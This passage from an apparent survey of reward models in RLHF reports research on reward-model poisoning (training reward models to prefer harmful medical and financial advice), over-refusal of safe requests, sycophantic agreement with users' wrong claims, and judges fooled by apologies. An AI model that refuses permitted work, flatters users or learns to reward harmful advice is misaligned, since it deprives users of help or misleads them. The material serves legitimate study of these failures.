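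The study also used sparse autoencoders to try to detect and repair the flips. For the Llama-based Skywork model, a classifier using the autoencoder's features distinguished rephrased HH-RLHF pairs from originals with 94.6% accuracy, while one using the raw hidden states reached 50.9%, about the same as guessing. Some of that success may come from recognising GPT-4o's prose, since GPT-4o wrote all the rephrased replies and none of the originals.

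A small correction to the score, learned from the autoencoder's features, restored the right preference in 81.3% of the pairs with added sentences but only 20.5% of the rephrased ones. This is probably because added sentences activate a few recognisable features, whereas rephrasing spreads its effect over many small changes in wording. A reward model trained specifically for safety had the same weakness.

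### Reversing the penalty in one domain

Puri and Prakash measured how far the penalty reaches by trying to reverse it. Earlier research had shown that a language model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Puri and Prakash asked whether a reward model trained to prefer harmful advice on one subject would also prefer it on others.

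Researchers trained two Skywork-Reward-V2 models a little further, each on 1,000 preference pairs about either medicine or personal finance. Each pair contained a sound reply and a plausible but harmful one, with the harmful reply marked "chosen". In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The sound reply says that a medical professional should see the child that day, while the harmful one says that there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. Neither reply is rude, and across the training pairs the sound and harmful replies were similar in length and use of hedging words. Half of the harmful replies recommended a dangerous action and half discouraged a necessary one, so the model could not succeed by learning to prefer action or inaction.

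The test used 799 new pairs covering eight subjects, including law, careers, relationships and home safety. A different language model had written them, so it is unlikely that the reward models were just recognising one writer's style. Before the extra training, neither reward model preferred the harmful reply in any pair. Afterwards, the Llama-based model preferred it in 87.6% of pairs if trained on medicine and 97.6% if trained on finance. The figures for the Qwen-based model were 91.5% and 95.7%. After medical training, the preference for harmful replies reached 100% on home safety and was lowest on relationships, at 55%.

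On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical training and to 79.0 after financial training, still above the unaltered Qwen-based model's 77.9. Its safety score fell from 96.3% to 85.3% and 89.8%, respectively. A developer who checked only the benchmark results would think the altered model was a respectable reward model. Puri and Prakash didn't train a policy against it, so the damage it would do is plausible but untested.

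### Whether any narrow training would do this

The researchers trained a control model to separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of narrow training. They used 1,000 medical pairs in which both replies were sound and the politer one was "chosen". The control preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs, far below 87.6% but still above zero. The politer replies in its training pairs were 29% longer, hedged more and gave fewer specifics, and the harmful replies in the test also tended to hedge more and sound more reassuring. Training on politeness may therefore have slightly increased the model's preference for harmful advice written in a similar style. When the researchers let training adjust all the weights, instead of a small set of added ones, the control's figure rose to 19.4%.

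Puri and Prakash also used the harmful pairs to train the language models from which the reward models had been built. They tried imitation of the harmful replies and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then measured how often the language model gave the harmful reply in a test pair a higher probability per token than the other reply. For Llama, this share was 24.8% at the start, about 55% after imitation and 67% to 71% after DPO. For Qwen, it reached only about 30% after DPO.

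They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than the language models beneath them. The comparison gives some support for this, but the two measures are not equivalent. A reward model's score only ranks replies, while the probability a language model assigns to a text also depends on how ordinary its phrasing is. Those probabilities can also shift without changing what the model writes. After DPO, none of 800 generated answers to general questions was misaligned.

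### A turn of about one degree

The reversal involved a surprisingly small change inside the network. The scalar head's weights w and the final hidden state h each have a length and a direction, so the score, leaving out the constant b, can be written as

r = |w| × |h| × cos α

where α is the angle between them. In the original Llama-based model, |w| was 0.99 and |h| about 145 for both kinds of advice, so only the angle separated them. Sound advice lay at 77.9° from the head, which gives an average score of about 30. Harmful advice lay at 92.8°, which gives about −7.

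| Further training | Prefers harmful advice | Sound score minus harmful score | Angle, sound advice | Angle, harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.1 | 77.9° | 92.8° |
| Politeness | 9.5% | 3.0 | 89.9° | 91.1° |
| Harmful medical advice | 87.6% | −2.6 | 90.0° | 89.0° |
| Harmful financial advice | 97.6% | −3.6 | 90.3° | 88.9° |

All three kinds of training shrank the gap between the two angles. The politeness control lost 92% of the original gap without reversing the order, so the shrinkage comes from narrow training in general. Only the harmful pairs reversed the order, moving harmful advice past sound advice by 1.0° to 1.4°. The gap also shrank before the model's preference reversed. After 10 of 63 training steps on medical pairs, most of the gap had gone, but the model still preferred harmful advice in only 8% of pairs. Puri and Prakash do not claim that the reversal requires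 a smaller gap. To test whether it does, they suggest training a model on the same harmful pairs while forcing it to keep its original margins.

The scalar head turned by less than half a degree, so almost all of the change was in the layers below it. This complicates the idea that preference training mostly sets weights on existing features. The network may still have detected harm as before, but it now mapped harm to a final hidden state that the nearly unchanged head scored higher. The researchers caution that the head might have moved more with a higher learning rate or longer training.

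### How general the reversed preference was

Training on one thousand medical pairs also changed how the model scored legal advice, so its scores for the two subjects very likely depend on something shared. That shared basis would also help an ordinary penalty extend from the harms that annotators labelled to ones they never saw. This is an inference, because the experiment undid a penalty already learned from millions of pairs, and learning one may work differently.

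The subjects also seem to share something narrower than harm in general. Puri and Prakash tried 800 further pairs based on eight open-ended questions. The Llama-based model preferred the harmful reply in 16.9% of them after medical training and 36.9% after financial training, compared with 0.5% before and 0.1% for the politeness control. The rate depended heavily on the question. After financial training, it was 90% for a question that calls for advice about a husband and 3% for one about historical figures. On RewardBench 2's safety cases, where many of the right answers are refusals, the altered models lost accuracy but still chose correctly more than 80% of the time.

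A reward model can thus learn to prefer bad advice and still penalise most of the unsafe replies in a standard benchmark, which suggests that it uses at least partly different features to judge bad advice and unsafe replies. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs on two models from one developer. None of the training pairs contrasted an insult with a civil answer, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the altered models would have scored reply B above reply A.

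## Penalising harm and penalising unhelpfulness in one score

A reward model may detect unsafe replies and bad advice through different features, but the scalar head combines them into one number. This works for the question about the missing colon, because reply B is both abusive and useless, but it becomes a problem when the safer reply is less useful.

Suppose the same user asks for a Python program that records every key pressed on a computer. Parents and security testers use such programs, and so do password thieves. One reply supplies the program and the other declines. Most annotators judging harm will prefer the refusal, say 80%, but only 10% of those judging helpfulness will. By the formula for the best margin, the refusal should score 1.39 higher than the program on harmlessness and 2.20 lower on helpfulness.

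A single score cannot satisfy both helpfulness and red-team labels when they disagree about a refusal. In an example with invented voting shares, a dataset with equal numbers of the two labels gives the refusal 45% of the votes, and the best-fitting margin for the refusal is −0.20. With the proportions in HH-RLHF, about 73 helpfulness labels to 27 red-team labels, that margin falls to −0.90. The mix of labels therefore determines how cautious the reward model is, even if nobody chose the mix for that purpose.

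In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels mostly come with different prompts, which makes the task easier. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may in effect classify the prompt first, then favour a full answer to an ordinary question and a refusal of an attack. The request for a key recorder is harder to classify because it could be either an ordinary question or an attack.

### Training on one aim alone

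Bai and colleagues measured the conflict by training reward models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of label did much worse than chance on the other, meaning they usually preferred the reply that annotators had rejected. The likely reason is that in a red-team conversation, the reply that does more of what the user asked is often the one annotators marked as harmful.

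Models trained on a mixture could do well on both kinds of pair, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. The researchers also kept the data fixed and changed how much each kind of label counted:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The paper's explanation is that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

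Training a reward model on two tasks at once does not always make it worse at them. When Bai and colleagues mixed in comparisons between summaries, large reward models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. Helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to learn together because the more helpful of two replies can also be the more harmful.

### The missing example of a good harmless answer

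The red-team labels made the conflict worse. Annotators picked the more harmful reply at each turn, so the labels showed what a model should avoid but seldom what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request looks like. Chehbouni and colleagues found that few of the chosen replies were acceptable, which fits this explanation.

Bai and colleagues think that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good score on a red-team prompt. A policy only has to recognise that a request is harmful to give this reply, so it can learn to do so sooner than it learns to be useful. Many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. By then, harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the labelled data, while helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range.

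More labels of the same kind would not have solved this, because if a flat refusal is the least harmful reply in the data, the reward model has no example of anything better. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator" model that would explain what was wrong with the request and perhaps talk the user out of it. As a partial fix, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts when training the policy. They later advised having annotators choose the better reply. In early trials, however, some annotators found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful reply, and they made labelling errors.

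### Fifty-four small reward models

To examine the conflict in more detail, Tanwar and Atanasova trained six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from the SmolLM2 family, separately on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels, its harmlessness labels, and both. They ran each combination with three random seeds, producing 54 reward models. The table gives average accuracy on four tests in which the reward model chooses between two replies, so guessing would score 50%.

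| The better reply | Harmlessness labels only | Helpfulness labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an offensive request | 99% | 19% | 87% |
| Refuses a dangerous request | 96% | 0.2% | 42% |
| Refuses an unsafe request (XSTest) | 99% | 12% | 86% |
| Answers a safe question that sounds dangerous (XSTest) | 6% | 91% | 64% |

The last row includes requests such as how to kill a frozen Python process. Refusing such a request, which a model could safely answer, is *over-refusal*. The models trained only on harmlessness almost always scored the refusal higher, and the models trained only on helpfulness almost always scored it lower. Neither kind had learned much about distinguishing one request from another.

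Models trained on both labels usually scored lower than the single-aim model on the tests for that model's aim. Tanwar and Atanasova summarise this with "behavioural retention", the share of cases the mixed model got right among those that at least one of the two single-aim models got right. It averaged 62% on harmlessness tests and 57% on helpfulness tests.

That measure is strict, because a model that always prefers refusals and one that always prefers answers would between them get every case right, though neither could serve as a reward model. On the harmlessness tests, retention is almost the same as the mixed models' plain accuracy of 61%. Pooling the two XSTest rows (154 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones) gives a fairer comparison. The mixed models got about 72% right, against 61% for the helpfulness-only models and 41% for the harmlessness-only ones. Mixing the labels weakened both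 tendencies, but only the mixed models could distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones at all well.

Retention was high on coarse distinctions, reaching 96% on a set of ordinary instruction-following pairs and 87% on refusing offensive requests. It fell to 24% on a set of adversarial pairs designed to penalise replies that only look helpful. The harmlessness-only models got a surprising 74% of those pairs right, against 23% for the helpfulness-only models. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive replies. But the same models got only 18% right on an easy set where the more impressive reply was the better one. Marking down whichever reply looks more helpful would explain both the 74% and the 18%.

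### Neurons that serve both aims

To find out where the conflict arises, Tanwar and Atanasova looked at neurons, the units in a layer's feed-forward step. Each neuron outputs one number, its activation. For each reward model, they listed the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that model's kind of training data. They then set those neurons' activations to zero and tested the model again.

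In the harmlessness-only models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points on average and slightly raised accuracy on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness-only models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 5. The researchers infer that these neurons support one aim and suppress the other.

General damage to the models could produce much the same pattern. With the neurons silenced, the harmlessness-only models fell from 99% to 72% on offensive requests and rose from 6% to 33% on safe questions that sound dangerous. Both figures moved towards 50%, as they would if the scores were becoming noisier. The scores also bunched closer to zero. The neurons clearly matter to the ranking, but an increase from far below chance is weak evidence that they were suppressing helpfulness.

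About 50% of all the neurons listed for the two single-aim models appeared on both lists, compared with 30% for random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer. Some of the excess may come from the shared starting model, since a neuron that is highly active on all text would appear on both lists. Silencing the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while silencing the neurons on only one list never lowered scores by more than about 1.2 points. If the lists are equally long, the shared group is twice as large as the group unique to either list, but that alone would not obviously explain so big a difference.

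Activation patching tests the conflict more directly. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model from a helpfulness-only model and, separately, from a harmlessness-only model. They recorded +1 if both changes moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tests the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, so the shared neurons' activations from the two models tended to move accuracy in opposite directions. On helpfulness tests the average was −0.04, which shows almost no pattern. The evidence for a conflict over shared neurons therefore comes from only eight sets of test pairs, all about safety.

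### What models of this size can show

The largest of these models has 1.7 billion parameters, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. At this scale, Tanwar and Atanasova could train every weight in every model and repeat each run, so the conflict is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, their results suggest that the conflict shrinks as models grow.

In the SmolLM2 family, the smallest mixed model ranked 64% of held-out HH-RLHF pairs correctly, about 6 points below the single-aim models on their own kinds of pair. For the largest, the gap was about 1 point. As SmolLM2 models grew, their accuracy at preferring refusals of dangerous requests rose from 15% to 69%, while their accuracy at preferring answers to safe questions stayed between 66% and 68%. This agrees with what Bai and colleagues found up to 52 billion parameters. The largest mixed model was still far behind the single-aim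 models, which scored nearly 100% on the dangerous requests and 96% on the safe questions, so a small gap on familiar data can accompany a large one on borderline requests.

The neuron results are harder to extend to large reward models because they varied even among GPT-2 models. Silencing the chosen neurons had almost no effect in the largest one. Researchers can use the results to decide what to look for in large reward models, but not to predict what they would find.

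### Over-refusal in larger reward models

Widely used reward models with 8 to 27 billion parameters also score refusals inconsistently. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five such models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, with the reactions of 480 people in the United States. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of something related, a vague reply with general information and no explicit refusal ("partial compliance"), and a full answer.

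Participants liked full answers best. Among the four ways of withholding a full answer, they disliked partial compliance least, and it reduced positive reactions less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The reward models often gave partial compliance the lowest score of the four. When the prompt stated a malicious motive, several gave a flat refusal the highest score of all. On innocent-sounding questions, most models switched from favouring compliance to favouring refusals once the prompt included a malicious motive. But on questions that sounded harmful, two of the models ranked the full answer first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. Developers who chose different reward models could therefore train their policies to behave in opposite ways.

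User preference is also an unsafe standard. Zheng and colleagues found that participants reacted better to full answers even when playing someone with a malicious motive. The partial compliance they studied is also deliberately vague and does not disclose that anything was left out. A reward model that has learned to penalise vague answers such as "Programs can fail for many reasons" may therefore give it a lower score.

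Stock refusal sentences may be part of the cause. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals in a training set into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and the explanation that followed. They then trained language models to imitate the stock sentence, the explanation or both. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions after training on both parts and 71% after training on explanations alone. The loss of safety was small. The model's rate of complying with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. They suggest that models come to associate a stock sentence repeated after every harmful prompt with surface wording like "blow up", which also occurs in questions about balloons. These models learned by imitation, not from preference pairs, so the result only hints at what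 a reward model learns from chosen refusals.

*ContraSafe-VL* (2026) reports that training on safety preferences can also make models that handle both images and text refuse harmless requests more often than the base model does. Models trained on the paper's own dataset of contrasting safety pairs were safer and refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on the comparison datasets. Such results depend on how researchers count refusals. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), which detects refusals by matching fixed patterns of words, cautions that a refusal rate does not show whether the remaining answers are safe or helpful.

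### A reward for help and a limit on harm

One remedy is to score helpfulness and harm separately, as Meta did for Llama 2 by training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) object that developers who combine such scores have to set the balance between them by hand. Their method adjusts the balance during training.

Annotators check each reply against 14 categories of harm and mark it as safe or unsafe. They then rank the replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. With separate rankings, annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

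The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a *cost model*, C, which gives more harmful replies higher numbers. For each pair, its loss is

loss = −ln σ(C_worse − C_better) − ln σ(s_worse × C_worse) − ln σ(s_better × C_better)

where s is +1 for a reply that annotators marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the cost of unsafe replies above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. This supplies the fixed zero point that an ordinary reward model lacks. In later rounds the cost model put about 85% of replies on the correct side of zero.

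The policy then learns to earn the highest average reward it can while keeping its average cost within a limit:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d to make the limit stricter or looser. In practice, training maximises R − λC and adjusts λ as it goes. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, so harm counts for more, and once the policy meets the limit, λ falls.

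A fixed λ causes trouble, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the key-recording program has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and refusing to write it has a reward of −1 and a cost of −3. The refusal scores higher only if λ is above 0.8, so a lower weight lets the harmful program through. Now suppose the answer to a harmless question has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2, and refusing has the same two scores as before. If λ is above 4, the refusal scores higher here too, because it is slightly safer than an answer that was already safe, and the result is over-refusal.

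Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more, and of 0.5 or less, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable weight. Over three rounds of the full method, the share of harmful replies to their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges rated the final model much more helpful than the original. These results also reflect new red-team prompts added during those rounds, so the comparison with fixed weights is better evidence for the method itself.

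The method needs more labels and a second scoring model, and it limits only the average cost. If d is 0, ninety-nine replies with a cost of −2 and one very harmful reply with a cost of 20 satisfy the limit, because their average is −1.78.

### Writing down what a good refusal is

Developers can describe the reply they want when the red-team labels contain no example of it, a gap that separate scores do not fill. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a language model replaces the people who judge harm. It compares two replies under a list of written principles, and its choices become the harmlessness labels, so the labels no longer depend on each annotator's idea of harm. A principle can favour a reply that explains its objection over one that just declines. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* cites 2024 research by Lee and others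 in which AI labels led to similar performance to human labels on summaries and on helpful and harmless dialogue.

The policy may inherit the judge's caution. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives an example from training a model that uses tools. An AI judge compared four replies to a harmless request, two at a time, and each reply earned a point for a win and half a point for a tie. An answer based on the files provided came first with 2.5 points, but a refusal came second with 2.0, ahead of two answers that had not used the files, even though the judge was instructed to prefer helpful replies in borderline cases. The judge was also inconsistent. It preferred the best answer to the refusal, and the refusal to one of the weaker answers, but it rated that weaker answer equal to the best. The paper includes this single example to show that some excess caution remained.

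OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024 by Mu and others, split the written policy into separate clauses and give feedback on each. One clause might require a refusal to be brief, and another might forbid it to lecture the user. A developer can then correct preachy refusals by changing a clause instead of collecting new comparisons. But someone has to write the clauses, and a reply can satisfy all of them and still be an unnecessary refusal.

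### Rewarding the reply in between

OpenAI later changed what it rewarded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that training a model to choose between complying and refusing makes it depend too much on how the user words a request. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave full calculations for igniting a firework compound when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter question asking for the same information.

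Their alternative judges the reply instead of the user's apparent intent. One model scores its safety, s, from 0 for a serious violation of the written policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

reward = h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safe alternative or a clear reason for declining. With invented scores for the request for a key recorder:

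| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete program that hides itself from the computer's owner | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| How such programs work in general, and which parental-control tools to use | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

If the developer added the scores instead of multiplying them, a perfectly helpful but unsafe reply would get 1, the same as a safe but useless one. Multiplying gives both 0, so the policy gets a high reward only for replies that are both safe and helpful.

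To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one with the new method and one to refuse. On requests related to illegal activity, human reviewers judged 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, and rated a third fewer of its replies clearly unsafe. On prompts with malicious intent, an automated grader rated it more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain follows from how the scale defines helpfulness, since it gives a flat refusal the lowest mark and the new training rewards alternatives that earn higher marks.

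The two versions also differed in the example replies they learned to imitate, so the product formula may not explain all of the improvement. The method depends on a detailed written policy for each type of harm. The new version was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably minor. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.

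A developer can also use different rewards for different kinds of prompt. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, reward safe final answers on harmful prompts and helpful answers on harmless ones. The harmless prompts are meant to stop the policy from refusing everything, since a flat refusal would satisfy the safety reward. On harmful prompts, they also reward the model for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning before it gives a safe answer, on the theory that this helps it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance between safety and over-refusal among open models of its size and type.

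This approach needs prompts already sorted into harmful and harmless, and the sorting is hardest for requests like the key recorder. When Kim and Kumar applied the combined reward to the whole output, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Training became stable only when they scored the reasoning and the final answer separately and applied each reward to its own part of the text.

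## Cues that the model mistakes for quality or harm

A reward model may score a property that only tends to accompany helpfulness or harm. A *spurious cue* is a property that is more common in preferred responses in the training data but doesn't make them better. In the three-feature example, a single label gave length a positive weight just because the better reply was longer. The loss depends only on which reply was preferred, so the model can learn to reward any property that preferred replies tend to share.

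Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many such cues are partly informative. A longer answer often contains more of what the user needs, so a reward model that ignored length would discard some evidence of quality. The model errs when it rewards length that adds nothing. To find such errors, researchers keep the content of a reply fixed and change only the cue.

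*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on five reward models. Four are recent models that score well on benchmarks, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth is an older DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant.

### Length

School maths problems are suitable for testing length bias because an answer can be made longer without becoming less correct. For each problem, Fein and colleagues had a language model write a wrong answer, a correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the correct ones 171 and the padded ones 477. A reward model with no length bias would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with and without the padding.

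All five models had a length bias, but not in the same direction. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was of ordinary length, yet it usually ranked a padded correct answer above the wrong one. It was evidently responding to length rather than the arithmetic. Padding the correct answer made several of the newer models more likely to score the wrong answer higher. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long replies, which Fein and colleagues believe can introduce the opposite bias. A person might reasonably mark down a 477-word answer to a simple sum, but ranking it below a wrong answer would be hard to justify.

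The same reward model can appear to favour longer or shorter replies, depending on the test. Across the replies in RewardBench 2, the Llama-based Skywork model gave longer replies somewhat higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.27 (DeBERTa's was 0.61). Those replies differ in content as well as length, and the longer ones may be better. A developer who looked only at that correlation might add a length penalty to a model that already penalises padding too heavily.

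### Confident tone

To test for tone, Fein and colleagues wrote each answer in two forms, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model should rank the direct correct answer first, followed by the hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong answers. All five models scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. For the code question, a reward model could therefore score "I think line 3 may be missing a colon" below a flat statement that the error is on line 4.

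In another test, the researchers labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence. A well-calibrated model would favour the "high" label on questions where it could identify the right answer and the "low" label where it could not. The correlation between the preferred label and the model's correctness ranged from about 0 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for the Llama-based Skywork model.

### Agreement with the user

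If a user asks, "Is it the indentation on line 5?" when the real fault is a missing colon, a reward model biased towards agreement would score "Yes, it's the indentation" too high. Fein and colleagues tested for this bias by adding a user's suggested answer to factual and reasoning questions. They kept only the questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest without a suggestion, so a switch to the user's wrong answer could not be due to an inability to identify the right one.

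| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong user | Agreed with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI, Llama, 8 billion | 58% | over 99% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

A common explanation for why reward models favour agreement is that they learn it from the labels of annotators who like being agreed with. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), using the preference datasets HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). A language model rated how far each reply agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit endorsement, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. Its verdict on whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority verdict of three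 of the researchers in 92% of the 299 examples they labelled.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Preferred reply less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, annotators chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. If the replies did not differ in any other way, these rates would justify a reward for agreement of about 0.35 points in the first two datasets and about 0.10 points in the third, by the formula for the best margin.

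Some of this small preference for agreement is justified, because users are often right. When the user made a valid factual claim, annotators preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 14 to 15 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When the user made an invalid claim on a moral or personal matter, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The claim that annotators simply prefer agreement therefore fits Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for their favourite answer, much better than it fits Community Alignment, which recruited annotators from several countries to study differences in values.

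A reward model could still learn a bias from the labels that the annotators don't have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when a dataset is full of valid claims, its labels favour agreement for good reasons, but a reward model may learn to favour agreement whether or not the claim is valid. They did not train reward models on the three datasets, so it is unknown how much of the 24% to 63% comes from the labels.

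### Formatting and familiar styles

Formatting has a large effect on many reward models. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used RM-Bench to test six reward models built on Llama 3.1. The benchmark presents correct and incorrect answers with and without headings, bold text and lists. When both answers had the same formatting, the models' average accuracy was 74%. It rose to 88% when the correct answer had more formatting and fell to 46%, below chance, when the incorrect answer had more.

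A less visible cue is resemblance to the writing of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 replies written by 24 language models and measured how predictable each reply was to ten language models, some of them the base models of the reward models under test. For each language model m, they calculated

style score = predictability to m − median predictability to the other nine

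A high style score means that a reply reads more like m's writing than the other models'. The correlations between the reward models' scores and these style scores averaged only about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative, which would account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how it ranked the replies. Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models pick up these preferences from datasets dominated by a few model families. However, the test does not fully separate style from quality, because a language model that writes better answers would also produce a positive correlation.

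### Harmless text marked down for its wording

Some cues lower the score a reward model gives to text that has nothing wrong with it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Non-speakers often perceive it as offensive, and earlier research found that toxicity detectors were more likely to label tweets written in it as offensive.

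Researchers translated 1,843 pairs from RewardBench, excluding programming questions, into African American English using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. They tested 17 reward models on both versions. Accuracy was on average 4 percentage points lower on the translated pairs, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one pair, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model scored the refusal higher in the original wording, but scored the reply that gave out a PIN higher when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Unfamiliar dialect can thus lead a reward model to score a harmful reply above a refusal, as well as lower the score of a harmless reply.

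All 17 models scored replies translated into African American English lower than the originals. They gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English even when the user wrote in African American English.

The results were mixed for text that people had written themselves. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 social media posts and other texts in African American English, each with a human translation into mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the African American English versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. Part of the penalty in the first test may therefore be for awkward translation, since student speakers of the dialect had rated the rule-based spellings only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But this second test also has limits, because the human-written texts had no prompts and were mostly tweets, which reward models do not normally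 score.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) gives evidence against a uniform penalty on African American English. Eight of the ten reward models showed a significant gap between standard and African American English, but every model's preferred dialect changed with the type of task. Words found only in African American English scored higher than words found only in standard English, so a penalty on particular words can't explain the gap. A fixed bonus for African American English would correct the scores on some tasks and distort them on others.

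These experiments measured overall scores and did not isolate toxicity. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) did measure toxicity ratings, and found that 18 of 19 language models rated speakers of African American English as more toxic. Those models were annotators, but a reward model trained on their labels could learn the same bias.

Christian and colleagues found that ordinary words such as "homosexuals" received low scores, which is another form of this error. They compare it to hate-speech detectors that wrongly flag words like "mosque".

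### Harm in polite wording

"Perhaps programming asks a lot of someone with your abilities" insults the user much as reply B does, but in courteous language. A model that relies on hostile wording will miss the insult. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a test of a toxicity classifier on 4,000 online comments. The classifier missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments, or 38%, and these were typically indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context. It wrongly flagged 118 of the 3,684 harmless comments, about 3%, typically because they were political or emotional. Toxic comments were about twelve times as likely as harmless ones to be mislabelled.

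A language model acting as a judge can rate a harmful reply as safer because it contains an apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked eleven language models which of two replies was safer. In one test, the second reply was a copy of the first with an apology and a refusal added at the front. One such copy begins "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then supplies the requested tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. The correct verdict was always a tie, but nine of the eleven judges favoured the apologetic copy. For GPT-4 Turbo, the copy's wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points. Command R was an exception, with the copy's losses exceeding its wins by 49 points.

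The effect was smaller under realistic conditions. When the judges compared replies from two different models, adding an apology to one model's replies raised its win rate by up to 15 points. Refusals of unsafe requests usually include an apology, so the judges had probably learned to treat apologies as a sign of safety. Neither larger judges nor those that agreed most with human annotators were consistently harder to fool. These judges date from 2024 and earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

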